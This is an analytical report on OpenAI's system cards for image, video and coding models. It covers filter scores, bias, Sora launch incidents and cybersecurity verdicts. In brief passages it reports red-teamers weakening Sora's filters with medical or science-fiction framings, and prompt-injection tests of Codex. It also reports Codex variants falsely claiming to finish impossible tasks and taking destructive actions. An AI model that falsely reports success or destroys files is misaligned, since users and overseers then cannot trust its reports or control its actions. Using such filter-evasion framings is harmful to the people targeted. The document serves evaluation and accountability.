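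OpenAI loosened its rule on public figures. It had tried to block all pictures of them with DALL·E, but with GPT-4o it allowed pictures of adult public figures, subject to the same limits as edits of other people's photographs, and let public figures opt out. It still tried to block realistic pictures of public figures who are minors. OpenAI argued that the change would help education, satire and political speech. It was more cautious about artists, and added a refusal when users ask for images in the style of a living artist. It published no separate scores for either rule.

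Changes like these affect what a safety score means. A satirical picture of a president would have violated the DALL·E rule but may be acceptable under the new one. A developer can therefore raise its not_unsafe score by relaxing a policy, even if the system produces the same pictures.

### Bias compared with DALL·E 3

OpenAI gave DALL·E 3 and GPT-4o the same kind of vague prompts, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and classified the people in the pictures. It generated 20 pictures for each prompt and checked whether they were all alike.

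| Pictures of individuals | DALL·E 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% |
| White | 90% | 67% |
| Light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Prompts with more than one gender in 20 pictures | 35% | 46% |
| Prompts with more than one race in 20 pictures | 52% | 85% |
| Prompts with more than one skin tone in 20 pictures | 61% | 96% |

OpenAI also calculated Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly a set is divided among groups. The formula is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is each group's share. OpenAI scales the result so that 0 means everyone is in one group and 1 means an even split. For gender, the score for individuals rose from 0.17 to 0.27.

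That is much lower than the overall figures would suggest, since a single set with 79 per cent men and 21 per cent women has an entropy of about 0.74. OpenAI probably calculated entropy separately for each prompt and then averaged the results. If so, most prompts still produced almost entirely men or almost entirely women, which the overall figures partly hide.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o was less biased than DALL·E 3 on all its metrics. OpenAI's measures of variety support this, but not every racial or ethnic group appeared more often. In pictures of individuals, the share of Black people rose from 0 per cent with DALL·E 3 to 19 per cent with GPT-4o, while the share of East Asian people fell from 7 to 2 per cent. In pictures of groups, the East Asian share fell from 13 to 4 per cent.

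A separate test measured whether the models varied people's appearance where that would be wrong, for example in a picture of the American founding fathers. GPT-4o matched the expected appearance 97 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for DALL·E 3.

### Images 1.5: a launch without a card

The next generator, ChatGPT Images 1.5, came out on 16 December 2025 and seems to have had no card or addendum. OpenAI's *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025), the launch post, describes no safety tests. In the PDF of the next card, OpenAI links the first generator to its addendum but version 1.5 only to this post.

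According to the launch post, the new model kept people's appearance more consistent through repeated edits. This is useful for trying on clothes, but it also creates a safety risk because it makes it easier to place a recognisable person in a scene that never happened. OpenAI may well have tested for this risk internally, but it published no results.

In the next card, OpenAI writes that the safety stack for Images 2.0 rests on the same foundations as the one for Images 1.5. Readers have no document showing how well the 1.5 stack worked, so they have to go back to the 2025 addendum, which covers an older model.

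### Two modes with nearly the same result

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (21 April 2026) covers a model with better general knowledge and more realistic output. The system has a standard (or "instant") mode and a thinking mode. In thinking mode, it can reason about a request, search the web and make several pictures from one prompt.

OpenAI now describes the first layer of the safety stack as classifiers that check a request before it reaches the image model, and no longer lists the chat model's own refusals separately. The reasoning monitor now checks the text and pictures that go into the image model as well as the finished picture.

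OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce forbidden pictures. It let the model generate the pictures and had a grader judge each one, using the consensus of ten judgements. For every violating picture, OpenAI worked out whether the prompt check or the image check would have caught it. Because thinking mode produced few violating pictures the first time, OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

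| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share of these caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all pictures | 0.87% | 0.84% |

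The last row comes from multiplying the share of pictures that violate policy by the share of those that the filters miss:

- Instant mode: 22.0% × 3.94% ≈ 0.87%
- Thinking mode: 6.7% × 12.5% ≈ 0.84%

The filters perform much worse in thinking mode, but they have far fewer bad pictures to catch. OpenAI explains that it trained thinking mode to turn harmful requests into safe ones. For example, a user who asks for a gory accident scene might get a picture of an ambulance at the roadside.

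OpenAI does not explain why the filters caught a smaller share of what remained. Thinking mode probably handles the most obvious requests itself, so the remaining violations come mostly from requests whose purpose is hard to recognise, including for the filters. The steep fall in the prompt check's catch rate fits this explanation. Alternatively, thinking mode may add details to a short prompt, so that the picture violates policy even though the user's words looked harmless.

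The filters missed 27 of 685 violating pictures in instant mode (3.94 per cent) and 58 of 464 in thinking mode (12.5 per cent). If OpenAI had tested only instant mode and assumed the same miss rate in thinking mode, it would have expected about 18 misses there, less than a third of the actual number. If it had tested only thinking mode, it would have overestimated the risk in instant mode, expecting about 86 misses instead of 27.

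The filters' catch rate depends on which pictures the model sends them, so a new mode or a retrained model can change the rate even if the filters stay the same. OpenAI was therefore right to test the whole system in both modes. The two final rates were almost equal, but nobody could have predicted that from the instant mode results alone.

The equality is also less exact than it looks. With only 27 failures, the true rate for instant mode on prompts like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.3 per cent. The thinking mode result has an additional problem because OpenAI used each prompt more than once, so a few difficult prompts may account for many of the 58 failures. OpenAI also counted failures per picture, but a user in thinking mode can get several pictures from one request, which could make a failure more likely per request than per picture.

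Without the filters, instant mode would show a violating picture for more than one in five of these prompts, and thinking mode for about one in 15.

The card does not report a rate of needless refusals. In the 2025 addendum, extra safety came with many more needless refusals, so readers cannot tell whether the 99 per cent safe rate in both modes did too.

### Images 2.5 and a new way of counting

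People were making more than 3 billion pictures a week with OpenAI's image models when Images 2.5 came out on 8 September 2026, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). If one in a million were unsafe, that would be more than 3,000 unsafe pictures a week. OpenAI's tests used deliberately difficult prompts, so they cannot show the rate in actual use.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Sunburst and Flare. Language models now check each request before generation, replacing the earlier classifiers. OpenAI also began checking uploaded pictures and the accompanying text together, to catch edits that look harmless when either is checked alone.

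For each prompt, OpenAI recorded whether the system generated a safe picture, the safeguards blocked the request, or the user would have seen an unsafe picture. The table shows how often the last outcome occurred, including for Images 2.0, which OpenAI tested again as a baseline.

| Unsafe pictures shown (per cent) | Images 2.0 | Sunburst | Flare |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1.64 | 1.09 | 1.41 |
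| Sexual content | 2.07 | 0.52 | 1.04 |
| Hate | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Violence and gore | 1.93 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| Extremism | 2.56 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Self-harm | 1.51 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Political content | 1.06 | 0.35 | 0.71 |
| Abuse | 2.54 | 1.69 | 2.54 |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 2.45 | 2.86 | 3.27 |
| Other | 2.08 | 1.64 | 1.53 |

Both new models look better overall, but none of the differences in this table is statistically significant. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts, but all the results for extremism are consistent with a set of 39, in which case the fall from 2.56 per cent to zero was a single picture. The results for wrongdoing are consistent with 245 prompts, so the apparent decline there would be one extra picture for Sunburst and two for Flare.

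The other two outcomes show how much the system depends on its filters. Sunburst produced a safe picture for 87.7 per cent of the hate prompts but only 10.4 per cent of the sexual content prompts, where the safeguards blocked another 89.1 per cent. The low final figure of 0.52 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how Sunburst would behave in a product with weaker filters.

Overall, Flare produced safe pictures slightly more often than Sunburst (79.4 versus 77.0 per cent), but it also let slightly more unsafe ones through. As with the two modes of Images 2.0, a better result at one stage does not guarantee a better final result.

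### Why the cards don't show a trend

The unsafe rate was 2.9 per cent on the human red-team prompts in March 2025, about 0.9 per cent for Images 2.0, and 1.09 per cent for Sunburst. These figures are not a safe basis for concluding either that there was a large improvement after March 2025 or that there was a small setback with Sunburst.

Images 2.0 had a rate of about 0.9 per cent in both modes in April, but 1.64 per cent when it was the baseline in September. Sunburst therefore looks slightly worse than Images 2.0 if we compare the rates in their two cards, but about a third better if we compare both models on the September test. The second comparison is fairer because both models received the same prompts, although the difference could still be due to chance.

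The definitions changed as well. In April, OpenAI identified violating pictures and counted how many the filters would have caught. In September, it counted a prompt as blocked if the safeguards stopped it, which seems to include prompts that might have led to a safe picture. OpenAI also wrote in both cards that it had moved from checking outputs against forbidden categories towards judging the real risk of harm. This is probably a better way to measure safety, but some pictures that would have counted as violations in 2025 may no longer count.

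OpenAI could have made the results comparable across cards by running the first generator on the 2026 tests, as it did with Images 2.0 in September. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell from the cards how much safer image generation became between March 2025 and April 2026. They also cannot tell whether bias or needless refusals changed, because OpenAI published no figures for either in the cards for 2.0 and 2.5.

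The cards describe provenance tools, which help show where a picture came from, but give no results for them. The first generator attached C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin that people can remove, accidentally or deliberately, by taking a screenshot. OpenAI added an invisible watermark with Images 2.0 and adopted SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, with Images 2.5. None of the three documents reports how often these marks survive cropping or editing.

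Images 2.6 followed on 4 November 2026 and has its own card. ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reports that it can make animated GIFs, lets users edit individual frames, and keeps reference pictures so users don't have to upload them each time. Frames that are harmless individually can show a violent or sexual act when played in order. OpenAI would need to test GIFs separately, because results on still pictures don't measure how often the filters would catch this.

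## What did the Sora cards cover, and what did the app's launch show?

OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, to the public in December 2024 and Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Each model has its own short system card. Sora 2 added speech and sound effects, and it launched with a social app, also called Sora, in which people could put themselves and their friends into AI-generated videos. Within days, users were sharing videos of dead celebrities and famous cartoon characters, and OpenAI tightened its rules several times in October.

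### How the two cards differ

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) is roughly twice as long as OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which has six pages.

| | Sora, December 2024 | Sora 2, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| External red teaming | Testers in nine countries, more than 15,000 generations | Testers from OpenAI's Red Team Network, no figures |
| Weaknesses found | Several examples | No examples |
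| Published scores | Detection of children, nudity, election deception | Six categories of harmful content |
| Permitted users | Adults | Adults and teenagers |
| Preparedness categories | A short discussion without test results | No discussion |

According to the Sora card, red teamers found that prompts with a medical or science-fiction setting weakened the safeguards against sexual content until OpenAI added more protections. They also used the most worrying video they had managed to make as raw material for a worse one that no single prompt could have produced. Their work showed that OpenAI needed stronger filters to stop people from turning harmless uploads into erotic, violent or deepfake videos.

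OpenAI lists the subjects that red teamers covered for Sora 2, including youth safety and the use of people's likenesses, but does not report what they found.

### What the scores measure

The largest test in the Sora card covers a classifier meant to flag realistic pictures of children, but not adults or fictitious (cartoon) children. It flagged 1,555 of 1,589 realistic children (97.9 per cent). Of its 366 false alarms, 323 were fictitious children and only 36 were realistic adults. OpenAI appears to have swapped the accuracy figures for realistic and fictitious adults in its table, since they don't match the counts beside them.

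In the nudity test, checks on the prompt caught 97.25 per cent of about 200 samples that broke the rules. Adding checks on the finished video raised this to 97.59 per cent, a gain of at most about one sample. In a test on about 500 synthetic prompts, a filter for deceptive election content caught 98.23 per cent of the prompts it should have caught, and about one in nine of those it flagged was a false alarm. OpenAI also built tests for self-harm and violence but published no results for them.

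OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts from red teaming through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, one that does not refuse harmful requests. It then measured how well its filters sorted the resulting videos.

| Category | Unsafe content blocked (not_unsafe) | Harmless content allowed (not_overrefuse) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Sexual content, real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
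| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

These figures measure the filters on finished videos, not the model. OpenAI also checks prompts before generation, so users may have seen fewer unsafe videos than the table suggests. On the other hand, OpenAI used the red teamers' findings to tune its filters and took the test prompts from red teaming. It does not say whether it kept the test prompts separate from the findings it used for tuning.

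The score for sexual content without a real person's likeness is lower than Sora's score for nudity, but this is not evidence of a decline. The tests were different, and Sora's result comes from so few samples that its true miss rate could plausibly have been from 1 to 6 per cent.

### What each model took from earlier products

For Sora, OpenAI extended the methods it had used to filter training data for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, and drew on its earlier lists of blocked words. It also checked finished videos for child-safety violations by running DALL·E's image classifier on two frames per second, but it published no score for the classifier on video. A still-image classifier could miss something that appears only briefly, or an act that becomes clear only from movement.

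The safety stack for Sora 2 builds on those for Sora, DALL·E and GPT-4o's image generator. OpenAI refers readers to the Sora card for details of how Sora 2 prevents child sexual abuse material. Part of this inherited claim is weak because the rules on minors changed. Sora was for adults only, and OpenAI rejected requests to animate a picture of anyone who appeared to be under 18. Sora 2 let teenagers join, and OpenAI planned to apply stricter filters, rather than refuse automatically, when it detected a possible minor in an upload.

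The old test is still useful evidence that OpenAI can recognise children in still pictures. But it didn't test how well the filters work once the system allows a teenager to appear in a video. OpenAI also doesn't say whether Sora 2 used the same version of the classifier. The version it adapted for GPT-4o was much worse at recognising adults.

### Severe risks

The Sora card covers the four categories that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked in 2024. OpenAI had no evidence of significant risk in three of them, cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy. It reasoned that such risks come from models that work with computer systems, scientific knowledge or autonomous decisions, while Sora makes videos. OpenAI reports no tests to support this, but the argument is strong because a video generator cannot break into a computer.

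Persuasion was harder to dismiss, and OpenAI accepted that Sora could be useful for impersonation, misinformation and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). It added safeguards such as watermarks and blocks on well-known public figures, but did not measure how convincing the videos were or publish a risk level. By contrast, it had published a study of how persuasive GPT-4o's voice was four months earlier.

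The Sora 2 card does not mention the Preparedness Framework. Persuasion was the only category in which OpenAI had seen a potential risk from Sora, and OpenAI had stopped tracking it in April 2025. The Sora 2 table includes a political persuasion score, but it measures whether filters block forbidden content, not whether the videos change anyone's mind.

### The model and the app

All the scores in the Sora 2 card concern generated videos. Much of the rest of the card is about the app.

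| Part of the app | OpenAI's plans in the card |
|---|---|
| Access | Invitations for a limited group at first |
| Public feed | Stricter filters, with only content suitable for teenagers |
| Likeness | Real people appear only if they consent through the "cameo" feature |
| Uploads | Restrictions on photorealistic pictures of people and on all videos |
| Teenagers | Tighter filters, more privacy by default, limits on contact from adults, parental controls |
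| Enforcement | Reports from users, human review and penalties |

To make a cameo, users recorded a short video of themselves, which the app used to verify their identity and copy their face and voice. They could keep the cameo private, share it with friends or let anyone use it, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) explains. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reports that users could also start a video from a photo with no people in it.

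Red teamers "stress-tested product-level safeguards", but OpenAI published no results for the feed, cameos or protections for teenagers. The app had also had little real use before launch. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had opened the app to its own staff only the week before. It also listed addiction and isolation among its concerns, but the card covers neither.

### The first weeks

The app reached a million downloads in less than five days, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), an article on a University of North Carolina law journal's website. Copyright became a problem immediately. The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the model could use copyrighted material unless the owner opted out. Copyrighted characters appeared in videos: WAER's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) mentions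 a fascist SpongeBob in the feed, and 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* describes Pikachus on a grill.

404 Media reported that by 8 October the filters had become so strict that users complained they could hardly generate anything. OpenAI also switched from an opt-out rule to an opt-in rule for copyright owners, according to Creative Bloq. The change came between 3 October, when Newsio (2025) still described the opt-out rule, and mid-October.

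Videos of dead people caused a longer dispute. After complaints about videos of the comedians Robin Williams and George Carlin, OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, as Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) reported on 8 October. OpenAI let representatives of "recently deceased" public figures request that the figures' likenesses not be used in cameos, but did not define "recently".

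On 16 October, OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. announced that OpenAI was pausing the use of his likeness because of disrespectful videos. King died in 1968, so he would probably not have qualified under OpenAI's earlier policy, which limited requests to recent deaths. OpenAI's new statement, as quoted by Fortune (2025), does not include that limit. OpenAI now accepted that public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likeness. OECD's *OpenAI's Sora Sparks Deepfake Crisis and Emotional Harm* (2025) classifies the videos of dead public figures as an AI incident and not just a hazard, because they had already distressed families.

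The app also caused problems for living people. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that some users got around the limits on public figures within hours of the launch. By 6 October, OpenAI had given people more control over videos that used their cameos, according to a news report listed in OECD's *Families Condemn OpenAI Sora for AI-Generated Deepfake Videos of Deceased Celebrities* (2025).

The actor Bryan Cranston complained when his face and voice appeared in Sora 2 videos without his consent. OpenAI called the videos "unintentional generations" and strengthened its protections after talks with Cranston and his union, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens Sora 2 safeguards after Bryan Cranston's likeness appears without consent*. The National's *Innovation or digital deception?* (2025) had covered his complaint by 29 October.

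Third-party programs that removed Sora's visible watermark were already available a week after the launch, according to Wikipedia's *Sora (text-to-video model)*. They weakened a safeguard that OpenAI relied on to protect against deceptive videos its filters could not recognise. For example, Fortune (2025) describes a popular genre of fake doorbell-camera videos, including one of an alligator approaching a child. These videos show no public figure and probably break no rule, and without the watermark, a viewer may have no obvious reason to doubt them.

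NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reports in *OpenAI’s Sora* that it asked Sora for videos supporting 20 false claims and got videos for 16 of them. One resembled an American news report about a ban on migrants sending money abroad. Sora blocked a request for a video about COVID-19 vaccines and cancer, but NewsGuard could not tell why it blocked some claims and not others.

In November, the campaign group Ekō reported in *OpenAI's Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) that teenage accounts could make videos of school shootings, self-harm and drug abuse. Ekō and NewsGuard were looking for failures, so their tests do not show how common such videos were.

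### Did OpenAI foresee these problems?

| Problem after launch | In the Sora 2 card? | Published test? |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi imagery | Foreseen | Yes, for extremism and hate |
| Violence and self-harm videos from teenage accounts | Foreseen | Only for Sora in general, not for teenage accounts |
| Living public figures | Foreseen | No |
| False news reports | Foreseen as deceptive content | No, apart from some possible overlap with political persuasion |
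| Watermark removal | Only a general remark that no single solution exists | No |
| Dead public figures | No specific mention | No |
| Copyrighted characters | Absent | No |

Two of the biggest disputes were about what OpenAI's rules allowed and had little to do with faulty filters. At launch, the rules permitted many videos of copyrighted characters and dead public figures, so Sora 2 could have caused both disputes even with perfect not_unsafe scores.

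To address copyright in the first Sora, OpenAI built a filter to recognise third-party content and used a language model to replace branded objects in prompts with generic ones. It also rewrote requests for the style of a living artist. The Sora 2 card does not state whether OpenAI still did any of this.

The card was misleading about dead people. OpenAI wrote that it would block videos of real people unless they had consented through cameos. Taken literally, this would block videos of King and Williams, who could not consent. But OpenAI made an exception for the dead, and Futurism criticised the gap between that exception and the company's promise to block public figures.

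The Cranston videos broke OpenAI's own rule, so its safeguards failed. OpenAI could have tested for this fairly simply by requesting videos of several hundred famous people, by name and by description, and reporting how often the filters stopped them. It would also have needed a voice test, because the card's audio check uses transcripts, which show the words but not whose voice speaks them.

### The safety overview of March 2026

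On 23 March 2026, OpenAI lifted one of the main limits in the card. Its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) announced that users could make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people pictured had consented and that they themselves had the right to upload the photograph.

This was a weaker form of consent than a cameo, which required the person in the video to record themselves. For a photo, OpenAI relied on the word of the uploader, who might be the person misusing the picture. OpenAI said it compensated with stricter filters than for cameos, which it had renamed "characters", and even stricter ones for pictures of children. It also promised to watermark every such video that users shared.

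The overview has no test results. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* notes the absence of external evaluation data. Red teamers for the first Sora had already examined how people could turn harmless uploads into sexual or deepfake videos, so OpenAI knew what to test. In 2024, it also planned to let a small, closely monitored group upload pictures of people. Neither the Sora 2 card nor the overview includes results from that trial.

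OpenAI also changed its wording on watermarks. In its launch-day note, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), it wrote that all videos carried a visible watermark. In March, it wrote that "many" did, although every video still had C2PA metadata.

OpenAI does not seem to have revised the card when it lifted the limit. On 24 March, the web version of OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) still had the original text on restricting uploads of people and blocking anyone who had not consented through a cameo. OpenAI later added a footnote about the end of the product to the card's summary page, but did not change the sentence on uploads.

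The card describes the "initial launch" and warns that safeguards may change. But anyone who read it in late March would have got the wrong idea of what people could do with Sora. A one-page addendum giving the new rule and test results for the stricter filters would have fixed this.

### What is left of Sora

OpenAI announced the end of Sora the day after the new rule, Axios reported in *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sora had been using a lot of computing power, and OpenAI wanted the research team to concentrate on simulating the physical world for robotics. The company also dropped its plans for video generation in ChatGPT and wound down a $1 billion deal with Disney, according to Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026).

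The Sora app and website closed on 26 April 2026. TechInformed reports that developers could build Sora 2 into their own products from 6 October 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September 2026 as the end date for that service. OpenAI no longer lists Sora among its upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that the service ended on that date.

The model may return without the app. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported on a possible revival. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) adds that OpenAI was in talks with a start-up that makes AI video tools for film-makers. The start-up's founders include the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead research on Sora. The start-up would be able to customise the model substantially, though it is unclear whether it would get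 the weights.

If the deal goes ahead, the Sora 2 card will be of little use for judging the new product's safety, because the card's six scores measure OpenAI's filters, which the start-up might not use.

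## What do the addenda for coding variants test again?

A coding variant has the same modalities as its parent model, but OpenAI trains it further on programming and gives it tools to read files, edit them and run commands. This training is meant to make the model better at programming, whereas a voice or image feature mainly changes how a model communicates. The training can therefore change the model's dangerous capabilities as well as its behaviour.

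OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) covers codex-1, a version of the reasoning model o3 for the programming tool Codex. OpenAI added GPT-5-Codex to the GPT-5 card in September 2025, and its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) covered GPT-5.2-Codex in December. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) is a separate card rather than an addendum, perhaps because the model has no obvious parent model. OpenAI describes it as combining the coding of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning of GPT-5.2, and notes in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card that there is no GPT-5.3 Thinking.

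| | codex-1, May 2025 | GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent or baseline | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex |
| Harmful coding requests | Newly tested | Re-tested | Re-tested | Re-tested |
| Hidden instructions (prompt injection) | Newly tested | Re-tested | No result | No result |
| Sandbox and network limits | Described, not tested | Described, not tested | Described, not tested | Described, not tested |
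| Cybersecurity capability | Inherited | Tested, no scores | Re-tested | Re-tested |
| Biological and chemical capability | Inherited | Inherited | Re-tested | Re-tested |
| AI self-improvement | Inherited | Not mentioned | Re-tested | Re-tested |

### Harmful requests and hidden instructions

OpenAI built tests for codex-1 to check whether it refuses to write malware and ignores malicious instructions hidden in its working material. It published no scores on either test for the parent model, o3, so readers cannot tell how much the extra training helped. The table shows the percentage of acceptable responses, with the parent model's score where OpenAI gives one.

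| Variant | Test | Variant's score | Parent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1 | Hate | 97 | 100 |
| codex-1 | Malware requests, expert-written set | 98 | – |
| codex-1 | Prompt injection | 98 | – |
| GPT-5-Codex | Non-violent illicit requests | 85.8 | 79.0 |
| GPT-5-Codex | Harassment | 71.9 | 75.5 |
| GPT-5-Codex | Malware requests, expert-written set | 100 | – |
| GPT-5-Codex | Prompt injection | 98 | – |
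| GPT-5.2-Codex | Cybersecurity policy, real prompts | 92.1 | 96.6 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Cybersecurity policy, synthetic prompts | 93.9 | 99.3 |

The chat results for the first two variants are close to those of their parent models. OpenAI plausibly attributes GPT-5-Codex's small declines to noise. OpenAI's table shows that o3 did slightly better than GPT-5-Codex in the test for sexual content involving minors, although the text says GPT-5-Codex beat o3 on every baseline test.

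The December results are more worrying. GPT-5.2-Codex failed to follow the cybersecurity policy in 7.9 per cent of responses to real prompts and 6.1 per cent of responses to synthetic ones, compared with 3.4 and 0.7 per cent for its parent, GPT-5.2 Thinking. OpenAI calls this performance "slightly below" the parent's, although it had trained both models towards the same policy. It reports that GPT-5.3-Codex complies better than GPT-5.2-Codex but still slightly worse than GPT-5.2 Thinking.

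Codex scored 98 per cent on the test for hidden instructions both before and after it gained web access, but the later score is weak evidence about attacks from websites. When codex-1 launched, it had no internet access while it worked, so an attacker could reach it only through the user's code, its dependencies, or the environment the user had set up. By September, Codex could search the web and make network calls when running on a user's computer. OpenAI acknowledged that this gave attackers more openings, but it described the test in the same words as before and did not say whether it had added malicious web pages.

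GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which got its own card in November 2025, scored 100 per cent on the same test. Neither of the next two documents has a prompt injection score. The nearest substitute is in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the card for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 Thinking resisted 97.8 per cent of attacks in simulated emails and 99.6 per cent in function calls. But OpenAI had trained the model on other examples from the same data, and it warns that the scores don't show how well the model handles new attacks.

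OpenAI also dropped a test of honesty. Early versions of codex-1 often claimed to have finished impossible tasks. Extra training raised the share of cases in which the model admitted failure from 15 to 85 per cent. OpenAI published no such score for GPT-5.2-Codex, even though GPT-5.2 Thinking had just shown a deception rate of 25.6 per cent on impossible coding tasks, up from 17.6 per cent for its predecessor. OpenAI said some of that increase was arguably harmless, because the model sometimes tried to build the missing software from scratch, but a coding variant was still the obvious model to test next.

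One test was added only after the first variants were in use. It measures whether a model avoids destructive actions, such as deleting files or undoing a user's edits. GPT-5-Codex, tested retrospectively, scored 66 per cent, and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 76. There are no scores for the general models.

### Sandbox and network limits

A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the May addendum, OpenAI relied heavily on a sandbox without internet access, so codex-1 could not attack a website or send a user's code to a stranger even if it misbehaved.

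By September, users could allow internet access for a project and approve commands outside the sandbox. OpenAI kept the strict settings as the default and repeated much the same description in December and February. None of the four documents reports a test of whether the sandbox works, or safety scores for Codex with internet access on. Irregular, an AI security company, ran GPT-5.3-Codex with web search on and the sandbox off, but only to measure how good the model was at hacking. The May argument was good for the product at the time, but it doesn't apply to users who have turned the restrictions off.

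### How the cybersecurity verdict moved

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. A model could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws.

| Date | Model | Published evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2025 | codex-1 | Programming scores similar to o3's | Not High |
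| 15 September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | "Significant improvement" on two kinds of test, no scores | Not High |
| 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Three kinds of test and an outside evaluation | Not High, but High expected soon |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | Three kinds of test and an outside evaluation | No plausible chance of High |
| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Three kinds of test and an outside evaluation | Not High, but High expected soon |
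| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Passed the thresholds on all three kinds of test | Treated as High |

The argument for codex-1 was the weakest. OpenAI wrote that the additional training had not substantially changed the model's capabilities, and cited similar results on SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Fixing a bug is different from exploiting one or moving through a company's network. OpenAI also compared codex-1 with the version of o3 it had announced in December 2024, four months before the o3 card, without saying whether the card covers that version. The verdict was probably right, since later and stronger variants also fell short of High.

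From November, OpenAI used three kinds of test. Capture-the-flag puzzles measure whether a model can find and exploit flaws, CVE-Bench measures whether it does so consistently, and Cyber Range measures whether it can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for High, and it judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was not consistent enough.

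GPT-5.3-Codex matched GPT-5.2-Codex on the puzzles and scored 90 per cent on CVE-Bench, up from 87. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gain amounts to about three more successes in 102 attempts and could easily be chance. Cyber Range provides stronger evidence of improvement. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one, it had to notice that a server was running a modified program, find a copy of the program, and identify and exploit a weakness in it to take over the server. Earlier models had managed this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed. But a model passes a scenario if it succeeds once in 16 attempts, so Cyber Range measures capability more than reliability.

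OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could no longer rule out that level of capability, though it had no definitive evidence that the model reached it. Fortune (2026) quotes a less cautious post from Sam Altman, who called the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

### Why the parent's verdict is weak evidence

Programming and hacking share many skills, including reading unfamiliar code, finding mistakes in it, and trying one command after another until something works. A developer should therefore expect training that makes a model better at programming to make it better at hacking too. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI also trained GPT-5.3-Codex specifically to identify software vulnerabilities. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that even general improvements "translate to capability jumps in specialized domains such as cybersecurity".

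The September addendum gave no figures for GPT-5-Codex, but two months later OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) compared GPT-5-Codex with GPT-5. The card also includes results from Irregular, which later tested GPT-5.2-Codex against GPT-5.2 Thinking.

| Test | General model | Coding variant |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Range: GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Cyber Range: GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
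| Cyber Range: GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex | 7 of 11 | 8 of 11 |
| Irregular, all challenges: GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 29 of 41 | 26 of 41 |
| Irregular, network attacks: GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex | 100% | 68% |
| Irregular, finding and exploiting flaws: the same two models | 80% | 75% |
| Irregular, avoiding detection: the same two models | 53% | 52% |

The coding variants do better in OpenAI's tests, while the general models do better in Irregular's. One reason may be compaction, which lets newer Codex models keep working after reaching the limit on how much text they can handle at once. OpenAI used it fully in its November tests and Irregular did not. Compaction probably isn't the whole explanation, because Irregular used it with GPT-5.3-Codex, which still didn't beat GPT-5.2 Thinking in any of the three categories. The test set-ups also differed in other ways.

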